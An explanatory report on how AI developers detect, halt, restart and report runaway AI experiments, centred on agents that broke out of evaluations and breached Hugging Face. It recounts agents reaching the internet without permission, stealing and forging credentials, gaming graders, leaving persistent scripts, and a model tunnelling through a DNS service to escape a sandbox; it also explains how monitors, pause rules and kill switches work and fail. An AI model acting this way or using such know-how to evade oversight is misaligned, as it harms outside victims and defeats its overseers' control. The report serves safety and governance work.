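OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to reinforcement learning and to evaluations of its most advanced models. It wants to eventually cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security controls, among other things. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page a responder at any hour.

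The 30 minutes is a target, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets it. The period starts when a monitor surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the agent acted. If a monitor takes six hours to reach a transcript, OpenAI could meet the target with an alert that arrives six and a half hours after the agent acted.

OpenAI estimates that this system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since agents had been reaching the internet for more than three days before a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential settings. A page sent 24 hours before that disclosure would have come about five hours before an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the message board.

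Still, this is a company's estimate of how a new system would have handled an incident the company had already studied. The company gives no figure for how many false pages the same settings would have produced. The estimate also covers only the alert, not the response to it, and on June 27 the evaluation continued even after an alert reached the on-call staff.

### The time budget

How fast a response has to be depends on how fast the harm grows. An experiment has an adequate response only if

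**time to detect + triage + decision + halt < time to serious harm**

where both sides start at the first harmful act. Triage, decision and halt together make up the time to stop. Because the terms add up, the longest one is usually the best place to save time.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from one machine to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's current targets allow 30 minutes for notification and another 30 to rule out a false alarm before staff are expected to pause the activity. If administrator-level access counts as the serious harm and the full 13 hours was available, that would leave about 12 hours for a monitor to notice the intrusion and for staff to halt the runs.

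Even the slower pace of July 19 could have been enough. OpenAI's responders took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first halts. At that speed, they would have had more than seven hours to detect the intrusion, minus the time needed to finish stopping the runs. OpenAI took nine days to find out about the break-in, so faster shutdown tools alone would not have helped.

However, 13 hours is a generous estimate of the time available to respond. At 04:35 on July 11, agents uploaded the file that made Hugging Face's server disclose its settings three minutes later. By 05:04, working credentials were on the message board. If the leak of those credentials counts as the serious harm, responders had only 29 minutes, less than OpenAI's target for notification alone. No on-call team could be relied on to intervene that quickly, but a live monitor could have prevented the leak by blocking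 the upload.

The other way to gain time is to react to an earlier event. The agents' first contact with the internet on July 8 harmed nobody, but it broke a rule of the experiment, and a response that began then would have had three days. An alarm is therefore most useful to a human team if it goes off when agents first cross a boundary, because once an attack on an outsider is under way, people may be too late to prevent the worst harm.

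The agents' speed also makes it risky to leave a run going during triage. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute on average. At that rate, the agents would take about 150 more actions during half an hour of triage.

### Why most alerts are false

Responding to early signs means responding to many false alarms, and this can happen even with a good monitor. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 runs a day and one run in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 95 percent of harmful runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

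On these numbers, a harmful run occurs about once every ten days, or 0.1 times a day, and the monitor produces 0.095 real alerts a day. The harmless runs, almost all of the 10,000, produce about ten false alerts a day. The share of alerts that are real is

**0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 10) ≈ 0.9 percent**

A responder would read about 105 false alerts for each real one. At ten alerts a day, one person could check them all, but would learn to expect false alarms. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99 percent of the time, and could go for weeks without discovering that they had missed a real one. Even a conscientious responder will tend to look for the innocent explanation first, since it is nearly always right.

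A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught every harmful run, only about 1 percent of alerts would be real. Cutting false alarms by 90 percent would raise that share to almost 9 percent. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 percent, there would be 100 false alerts a day, and fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real.

Real monitoring systems produce many flags. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1.2 percent of the internal traffic it checked, and another flagged about 1 percent. These figures count pieces of traffic, not whole runs, so they are not directly comparable with the example. A second stage discarded 95 percent of the second monitor's flags, and researchers read around 50 agent transcripts a week. In an extreme case, the first stage of Anthropic's later search for internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, of which only seven,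 fewer than one in a million, belonged to confirmed incidents. That stage was a deliberately crude filter, though, and nobody would page staff based on its flags alone.

Human reviewers at Anthropic have in some cases dismissed correct flags from the automated monitors that check its models' training tasks, treating them as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use for longer. Real problems were not rare in Anthropic's training environments. During a month-long freeze this spring, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed. By then, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them, so workload may explain the reviewers' mistakes better than rarity does. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

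The calculation also assumes that harmful runs are rare and unconnected. That fits Anthropic's intrusions fairly well, but not OpenAI's July evaluations or AISI's test, where many runs misbehaved together. Alerts from such runs should also arrive together, and a cluster is much harder to dismiss than a single alert. Base rates also do little to excuse the June 27 decision, because the responders had already found out what caused the alert.

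### Severity tiers and escalation triggers

The usual remedy is to sort alerts by severity and page someone only for the worst. In the invented example, suppose an alert pages a responder only if the agent has reached a system outside the test, and that 80 percent of real alerts but only 1 percent of false ones pass this check. The responder would then get a page about every six days, and about 43 percent of pages would be real, which is often enough for people to take them seriously.

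The drawback is that one real alert in five goes into the ordinary queue, or about seven a year in the example. If staff don't read the queue until the next morning, an attack that escalates in 13 hours may be over before they see the alert. The lower tiers therefore also need deadlines, based on how fast each kind of harm could grow. Several alerts of the same kind from different runs should also move up a tier together.

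Sorting can also go wrong when the upper tiers leave out a type of harm. Anthropic's system flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage never passed them to a person. Anthropic thinks this was probably because that stage focused on the pathways considered most dangerous, such as sabotage, rather than on accidental destruction.

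Escalation triggers deal with this because they apply regardless of what the first reader thinks of the event. OpenAI is writing a set for its safety incident plan, covering behaviours that include attempts to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. For training runs, it plans thresholds that separate problems needing immediate containment from those it can correct during the run or before the next one.

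The responders on June 27 had evidence of at least the first two behaviours. Under a rule of this kind, their view that the run could continue would not have been final, and news of the message board should have reached the leaders who did not know about it when the evaluations restarted. The trigger would need to distinguish the target's defences from the laboratory's own, because agents in a hacking evaluation constantly try to get round boundaries as part of their task. Without that distinction, the many false alarms would return.

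## Who may stop an experiment, and how it is stopped

An escalation trigger alerts someone who can respond to a problem. That person needs both the authority to halt the experiment and a working way to do it. A responder without that authority must wake a manager first. Even when a manager with full authority orders a shutdown, they may learn days later that a copy of the model is still in use, as happened at OpenAI in July.

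### Who holds the right to stop

The on-call responder is the only person sure to be available at three in the morning. Since the July incident, OpenAI has let the responders it pages end the experiments involved. But responders may be junior to the people whose work they halt and may know little about the experiment, so this power is of little use unless management backs those who exercise it.

A safety committee has more standing but acts more slowly. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group can therefore advise, but it has no authority to stop an experiment.

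OpenAI has since proposed a stronger check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continues. Several senior managers would review the documentation, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The reviewers would include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. This works for a decision that can wait for a meeting, but the responder still has to decide alone at night.

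Outside evaluators have a right to stop an experiment only if they run it. Greenblatt and his METR colleagues arrived after the attack, when there was nothing left to stop, whereas AISI could end its own runs. When outside testers run an experiment for Anthropic, the company can also stop the model, because by default it allows these test environments only one outside connection, to the interface that supplies the model's answers. Closing that interface would stop the model even if the tester's staff were asleep, but Anthropic would first have to know that something was wrong.

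### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new pause rule. After a paging alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

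Responders need proof that nothing is wrong before they let an experiment continue, so a slow or confused investigation leads to a pause. Without this rule, they would normally look for proof of trouble before interrupting expensive work.

This rule might not have stopped the June 27 run, depending on how "false positive" is defined. The alert that day was accurate, but people who expect hacking from an evaluation could easily count such an alert as false. The rule would be safer if an alert counted as false only when the event did not happen or was within the scope of the test, because an event can be harmful even when its cause is known.

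The rule also covers only the highest-priority alerts, and probing inside the research network might not have qualified. It is unclear who decides when the research team thinks an alert is false and the security team disagrees. OpenAI has promised to clarify decision rights for such incidents, including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment and approve the restart. Until it does, the simplest reading of the rule is that any paged team can insist on a pause, because teams that disagree have not conclusively ruled out trouble.

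### Who pays for a false stop

A pause costs money whether or not the alert is real. If the cost of pausing is C, the harm from continuing during a real incident is H, and p is the probability that the alert is real, then pausing is worthwhile when

**p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H**

Suppose a pause leaves $50,000 worth of computing time unused. Experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. If we use the lower figure for the harm and assume that a pause would prevent all of it, responders should pause when the chance of real trouble is above 1.25 percent.

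In the invented monitoring example above, about 43 percent of severe alerts were real, so pausing for each of them would be well worth it, even with one false stop about every ten days. Pausing would be justified even if each pause cost $1 million, since the threshold would then be 25 percent. Only 0.9 percent of the unsorted alerts were real, so pausing for every one would not quite be worthwhile at the lower figure, though it would be at the higher one.

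Counting the harm to Hugging Face, which these figures leave out, would lower the threshold further. Because that harm falls on outsiders, a research team that considers only its own delay will stop too rarely, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the people running the experiment. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines would hold the leaders in charge of a training run answerable for its safety documentation and any incident response, including in their performance reviews. That would give leaders a motive to accept stops. A responder who halts an important run for nothing needs protection, and the easiest way to provide it is to treat a pause under the 30-minute rule as correct even if the alert proves false.

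Some stops will be false alarms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for its model Astra, warns customers that the monitoring may sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, particularly during long agent runs. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. In an experiment, the responder could do this instead of the user.

### When nobody answers

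A responder may be asleep, on a plane or busy with another alert. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was building infrastructure to terminate evaluations if the people it pages do not respond within a "short period of time", but it did not say how long. The September guidelines extend the idea to training. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit.

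If acknowledging an alert switches off the automatic halt, someone could tap a button on their phone and go back to sleep without dealing with the problem. Responders did answer on June 27, so a halt that required an unanswered page would not have triggered. A better design would stop the run 30 minutes after the page, even after an acknowledgment, unless someone had recorded a reason to continue.

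Some events can trigger a halt automatically, without waiting for a person. By November, OpenAI was training its models without internet access and automatically stopping work if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Reaching the internet is a suitable trigger because it is clearly defined and has no legitimate reason to happen in an offline run. Halting whenever a monitor flags an agent as possibly deceptive would work less well, because it would stop many harmless runs.

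### Stopping one run, or every run

To stop a single run, responders should first halt the model's output. An agent acts by writing commands, so this prevents it from giving new ones. Programs it has already started may keep running, so responders next cut the sandbox's network connection. They then copy the disk and logs before deleting anything, and revoke every password and access token the agent could have seen.

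Responders should stop the model before cutting its network connection, because a model that is still running could look for a way around the loss of access. OpenAI found that, during training, the models involved in the July incident probed their environments most when the expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. If responders can't stop the model quickly, they should still cut the connection, but from outside the sandbox. On July 19, OpenAI's agents had enough access to create new entry points from the internet into the company's cloud network, and responders had to block them from creating more.

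Stopping all runs of an evaluation requires a way to find them and to block new launches, because a colleague or an automatic scheduler could otherwise start the evaluation again. By July 20, OpenAI had blocked launches of ExploitGym and removed it from its list of available tests. At first, it also blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research sandboxes, including those running other experiments. This was sensible because agents in separate evaluations had been sharing tools and credentials.

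To stop all use of one model, responders have to find other teams' experiments that use it, saved checkpoints and models derived from it. They must also restrict access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that no one can load it again. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

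In reinforcement learning, some computers run the agents while others use the results to adjust the model, so halting the agents also cuts off new training data. Resuming is easier than most people expect, because the software regularly saves checkpoints and staff can restart from the latest one, losing only the work done since. A short stop over a false alarm therefore mainly leaves hardware idle. Responders should copy the current state before anyone returns to an earlier one, because investigators will want to examine the model that misbehaved.

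*Control Room* describes a central system OpenAI has since built to track every research workload in which a model produces output, including agents' attempts during training. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, about five actions a minute, an agent could take roughly three more actions in that time. OpenAI has not said how much of the delay on July 19 came from a lack of tools and how much from investigating and deciding. With this system, nearly all the remaining delay is in noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

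Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. But an ordinary software fault in Control Room could interrupt research across the company.

An incident on September 20 suggests that stopping tools need regular tests. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, recounts how an OpenAI research model had to identify the author of a blog post from inside a sandbox with no internet access. The model could still reach the service that turns website names into network addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. After a successful trial question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and the rest asked how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out. OpenAI's "kill switch failed", according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped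 containment* (2026). The incident came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company had strong reason to want a working switch.

### What a stop can leave behind

An attack can continue after the run that started it ends. In July, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public file for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agent that wrote the script would not have removed it, and any other agent that could edit the file could have kept using the script. A developer cannot clean up such a script alone, because it runs on somebody else's computer.

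A stolen key can also be used after the agents that stole it are gone. On July 13, agents took the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the accounts that the first agents created would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could forge new credentials. Responders have to replace the key and search shared storage for anything the agents left there.

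Cleaning up after an experiment takes longer than halting it. On July 19, an agent created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' work, so a model that has learned to cheat may already have passed some of that behavior on to other models. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for training systems that can identify all such uses of a misaligned model, so that staff can undo the effects if necessary. In practice, this means keeping a record of which model produced each piece of data, starting before anything goes wrong.

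Stopping an experiment may destroy the evidence needed to understand the incident. 卜 reports that the guidelines call for tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts from training, evaluation and internal use. Storing these continuously would let responders shut a run down at once without worrying about losing evidence.

### Pauses, freezes and a rollback

OpenAI and Anthropic have both interrupted work over safety concerns, for periods ranging from days to more than a month.

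| What the company interrupted | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training of Mythos Preview, February | Discarded three days of training | The model had begun to game its grading |
| Anthropic: changes to its reinforcement learning environments, April | About a month | Staff could not check or repair environments fast enough |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, summer | Two weeks | To strengthen research environments and extend monitoring |
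| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | To gather evidence from smaller runs and introduce new requirements |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models, from July | Briefly for internal ones; longer for some partners' tests | To add live monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, summer | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | To build a live monitor |

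The February rollback is the best example of a developer acting on an early sign. Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Although no outsider had been harmed, staff returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these behaviors and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

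A rollback works when staff can tell roughly when the behaviour began. That would have been harder with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that produced the model, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of those runs. When a behaviour increases gradually, no checkpoint is obviously safe, and staff might have to discard weeks of work or retrain the model to behave differently.

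In the April freeze, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments, the tasks and graders on which its models train, but did not halt all training. One reason for the freeze was that Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of runs, which could teach a model to hide its real thinking.

OpenAI's summer pause was also partial, as work on products and smaller-scale training continued. Forlini reports that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI also suspended any work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the workloads one by one, moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. The company reports "great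 cost and delays", which is credible given how much research the measure affected.

These cases show that a leading developer can stop valuable work for weeks and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence on whether a responder can stop work in half an hour, because most were planned decisions, made after the harm was known or the problem had built up, and management had time to choose what to exempt.

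### Restarting

Restarting an experiment needs more evidence than stopping it, because an unnecessary stop wastes time but a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, as OpenAI found in July.

Before resuming its cyber evaluations on July 7, OpenAI rebuilt the package server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which was some evidence that the repair worked. Agents still got out by another route within about a day of the restart. The failed attempts showed that some requests no longer worked, but they did not rule out other flaws, and the agents still had the same reasons to look for one.

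A better restart test would have checked whether the agents still tried to leave. OpenAI could have run a small batch of ExploitGym tasks while someone watched the network, and ended the trial at the first attempt. This test could still have missed the problem, because a few agents would have found less on a shared message board than thousands did. A cautious restart therefore adds agents in stages, with live monitoring at each stage.

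OpenAI's later restarts were closer to this. It required each workload to meet new conditions on isolation, monitoring and review, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. OpenAI says it held back its largest reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller ones, then restarted it on August 28. The September 20 escape, about three weeks later, involved an internal research model. Nothing suggests that the restart caused the escape, but it showed that OpenAI's new network restrictions still had a gap.

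OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming training with stronger defences. This time it had used its strongest models to attack the new environment and look for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. This test is much better evidence than three failed connections, because the attackers were about as capable as the models the environment had to contain.

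Anthropic has set conditions for some restarts. After the April freeze, each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. Some of the environments it paused in the summer needed a manual review before release and others needed an improved monitor, so the company could restart them one at a time.

Zinner asks whether a laboratory that has lost control of a model should alone decide when to try again. The laboratory knows its systems best, but it also pays for every day of delay. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this through internal review. Another member of the team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, the training team must reply, and senior reviewers then decide, 卜 reports. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. Clinical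 trials go further and include independent reviewers.

Whoever approves a restart should at least hear from the people who handled the earlier alerts. If the July 7 restart had required a signature from one of the June 27 responders, OpenAI's leaders would probably have learned of the message board in time.

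## Outside contacts and duties to notify

Stopping an experiment does not repair the damage it has done to other people's computers. Only the owners can do that, and they first have to know about it. Responders therefore need a list of outsiders they can reach at any hour and a named person to contact them. Several laws also require AI developers to notify particular authorities within a set time, but most of those authorities cannot limit the damage themselves.

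### Whom responders may need to reach

The most urgent contact is the victim, who can fix the vulnerability, replace stolen credentials and search for anything the agents left behind. The victim also has evidence that the developer lacks. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face could explain the attack only after combining their findings.

Agents may also attack from accounts and machines that belong to third parties. Between July 9 and 13, OpenAI's agents kept stolen credentials and attack code in a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. One agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. The company running such a service can freeze an account, save its contents and alert the customer. Saving the contents mattered in July, because OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from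 the storage account.

Software makers can repair a flaw for everyone who uses the product. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in JFrog's package server and test the patches. Platforms can make a warning believable. An agent in AISI's test had invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, so a warning from a stranger might have looked like another fake. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had dealt with and to remove what it had left on the site.

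An evaluation partner may control the machines the model runs on. Anthropic let a weekend pass before telling its partner Irregular about the three incidents it found in July. The delay probably made little difference because the runs were already over, but it would have mattered a great deal during a live attack. A contract with a partner should therefore include a phone number that someone answers on weekends.

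Forensic firms reconstruct an attack from logs and copies of disks. OpenAI used CrowdStrike, which assisted the company's outside lawyers. Companies often hire forensic firms through lawyers so that the findings can stay confidential if somebody sues. A retainer, a contract signed before any incident, settles price, access and confidentiality and lets the firm start the same day. But a firm that works for the company's lawyers is a poor source of information for the public, so a developer also needs independent investigators.

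Outside investigators are in short supply. In the first days of August, METR was investigating OpenAI's incident, discussing a review with Anthropic and working out the scope of another with AISI. A developer that waits for an incident before looking for a reviewer may have to wait for one to become available. It will also negotiate the scope when it already has some idea of what the reviewer might find. The scope agreed with OpenAI, for example, left out the company's own response. OpenAI was more forthcoming with data and, according to the investigators' report (METR, 2026), supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August after they pointed out gaps. An agreement signed before the experiment could give investigators the right to trace an incident back to its first warning sign.

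Other developers may use the same software or testing partner. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old runs, but AISI was still testing with open internet access days later, which suggests that a public post is not enough. From a direct message, staff who run evaluations elsewhere could have learned which tests to stop and what to search for in their logs.

### What earlier contact would have changed

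OpenAI first approached Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its data. If the two security teams had compared technical evidence that day, they might have found the connection three days sooner, provided Hugging Face had already noticed the name of OpenAI's package server. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but it would have given OpenAI a strong reason to stop ExploitGym before July 19, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems.

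That conversation depended on having a phone number and on somebody at OpenAI suspecting that the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI's records contained grounds for suspicion, because in May agents in an unrelated research run had used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. A sensible rule would require every developer running hacking evaluations to check its own logs when an unknown automated attacker hits an AI company, and then to call the victim's security team.

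In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, nobody could have listed the victims in advance. One had the same name as the fictional target in an exercise. Another ran a malware scanner that installed a package Claude had published, and Claude had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. The third turned up in a scan of roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic could not at first reach one of these organisations, but by September 9 it had notified everyone affected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

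A developer needs a procedure for contacting victims it has no existing relationship with. Some companies publish a security contact in a standard file on their website. If a victim doesn't, its hosting provider or a national cybersecurity agency can pass on a message. Responders should have these routes written down in advance, because a stolen password keeps working while they look for a contact.

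The platforms that agents pass through are much easier to predict. Agents went to Hugging Face for test material, to GitHub for a software project and to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to publish malware. A developer could arrange an emergency contact at each of a dozen such services before its next hacking evaluation. Those services could often reach the eventual victim faster than the developer.

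### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union each require AI developers to report certain incidents. Their definitions of an incident differ considerably, and the European rules may not cover a model that stays inside the laboratory.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Internal research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | Covered if training used enough computing power |
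| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, since amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Covered on a similar basis |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably not until the model is on the market |

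OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under California law. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so only the clause on deception could have required a report. The agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But the clause applies only if the deception was aimed at the developer, the test was not designed to bring it out, and it showed that catastrophe had become materially more likely. Lawyers could argue the last point either way. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall well outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

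California's law does fit internal experiments in another respect, because its threshold depends on the computing power used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations) and not on whether the model was released. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably met the threshold. The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the office could know something about a dangerous model before anything goes wrong.

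In Europe the position is nearly the reverse. The code's list includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so the break-in looks reportable. However, The Next Web argues that the duty to report applies only once a model is on the market, and the research model never was. OpenAI may have had to report anyway because of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell. One agent running on that model executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. But the version under test ran without its filters, and it is open to dispute whether that version was legally the same model as the product. If the research model had acted alone, the victim would have suffered nearly the same harm, but OpenAI might have had no duty to report it.

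None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. A developer could report to every authority on time while the company its model broke into knew nothing. Data breach laws do little to help victims learn of a break-in, because they mostly bind the organisation that lost the data, which must first discover the loss. OpenAI's planned escalation protocol will set out who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which lets the company decide when to notify them. Rep. Casar's office has pressed Anthropic on what it disclosed to victims, as well as to the government and the public.

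### Proposals for faster notice

A wider definition of an incident would bring reports in earlier. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes counting near misses, as aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens do. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if needed. It could then investigate, with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their security.

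Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, although he notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. Suppose his definition had applied to experiments in 2026, and OpenAI had filed a case for its research environment that included the claim that agents could not reach the internet without permission. An internal team saw agents reaching it without permission around May 26. OpenAI would have had to give notice the next day, more than six weeks before the break-in.

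Requiring notice of every weakened claim would produce a large number of reports. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox configuration mistakes, none of which led to a compromise of anything outside. Each of those could count as a weakened claim. An agency that received hundreds of such reports would face the same problem as a responder who gets a hundred false alarms for every real one, and it would know less about each experiment. Requiring immediate notice only when an agent has crossed the outer boundary, and a monthly list of other incidents, would keep most of the benefit.

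Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and also set up disclosure channels for developers' employees, with whistleblower protection. Such a channel would help in an event like that of June 27, when the company's responders knew what had happened and judged that it did not matter. Requiring the company to report does little good in that situation, but an employee who disagreed could have used the channel.

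Notifying an outside body is more useful if that body knows how to respond. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes setting up a link in advance between the laboratory, an independent evaluator, officials with the power to act and the bodies that oversee them. The laboratory would spend the first six hours preserving evidence and pausing access to the model where possible. Experts would diagnose the problem, and officials would decide what to do, because choices such as warning a foreign government involve trade-offs that technical knowledge cannot settle. Xiyue describes the proposal as early-stage.

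Under the timetable, officials make their decisions between 24 and 48 hours after the start, which is too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They would have had to rely on the laboratory's early pause for that. They could still have warned other laboratories and companies and decided whether the model stayed off, which are better uses of a government's time.

### Which governments can help

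The United States recently gained a body to notify, a federal task force on AI. On September 29 the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). President Trump then announced the task force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon.

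Anthropic gave the Super Intelligence Force its first case within days. The company had discovered in late September that its models had misused real websites. On October 8 it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department had processed none of them. On October 9 Anthropic gave the task force details and published its own report, which did not name the organisations involved. Some of the organisations had asked not to be named, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

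The task force responded with a public statement that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the visa applications had spurred this first "action". The statement goes further than the state and European laws in demanding full transparency towards the organisations affected. But it does not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues point out that it left penalties and enforcement unclear. "Immediately" is also ambiguous, since a company could read it as allowing time for an investigation or as requiring a call within the hour. Anthropic took roughly two weeks to give notice after discovery.

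The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February. At the meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches and hacks. Trump has called the underlying accord "morally binding", which is a weak basis for a duty that the task force describes as compulsory.

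In the October case the task force could apply pressure, but it had nothing left to contain because the visa applications had stopped and Anthropic had contacted the State Department itself. A reporting system would help most if the people reading the warnings could also act on them, for example by finding the security staff of a company that doesn't answer its email. The plans so far mention no such team. Experience with the FBI in July was not encouraging either, since Hugging Face had gone to the bureau but the two companies made the connection themselves.

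Britain has more technical capacity readily available. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI staff ended the July runs and that the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cybersecurity agency, later the same day. The centre also runs a free service that warns registered organisations of possible attacks on their networks, which is the sort of service a developer needs to alert a victim it cannot reach directly. But AISI had the advantage of being part of the government it was notifying. A private developer with a runaway experiment could not assume that the institute would take charge of the response, because the institute's job is to evaluate models.

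China has the most developed emergency planning on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Unlike the American and European reporting rules, this framework treats preparation as part of emergency response.

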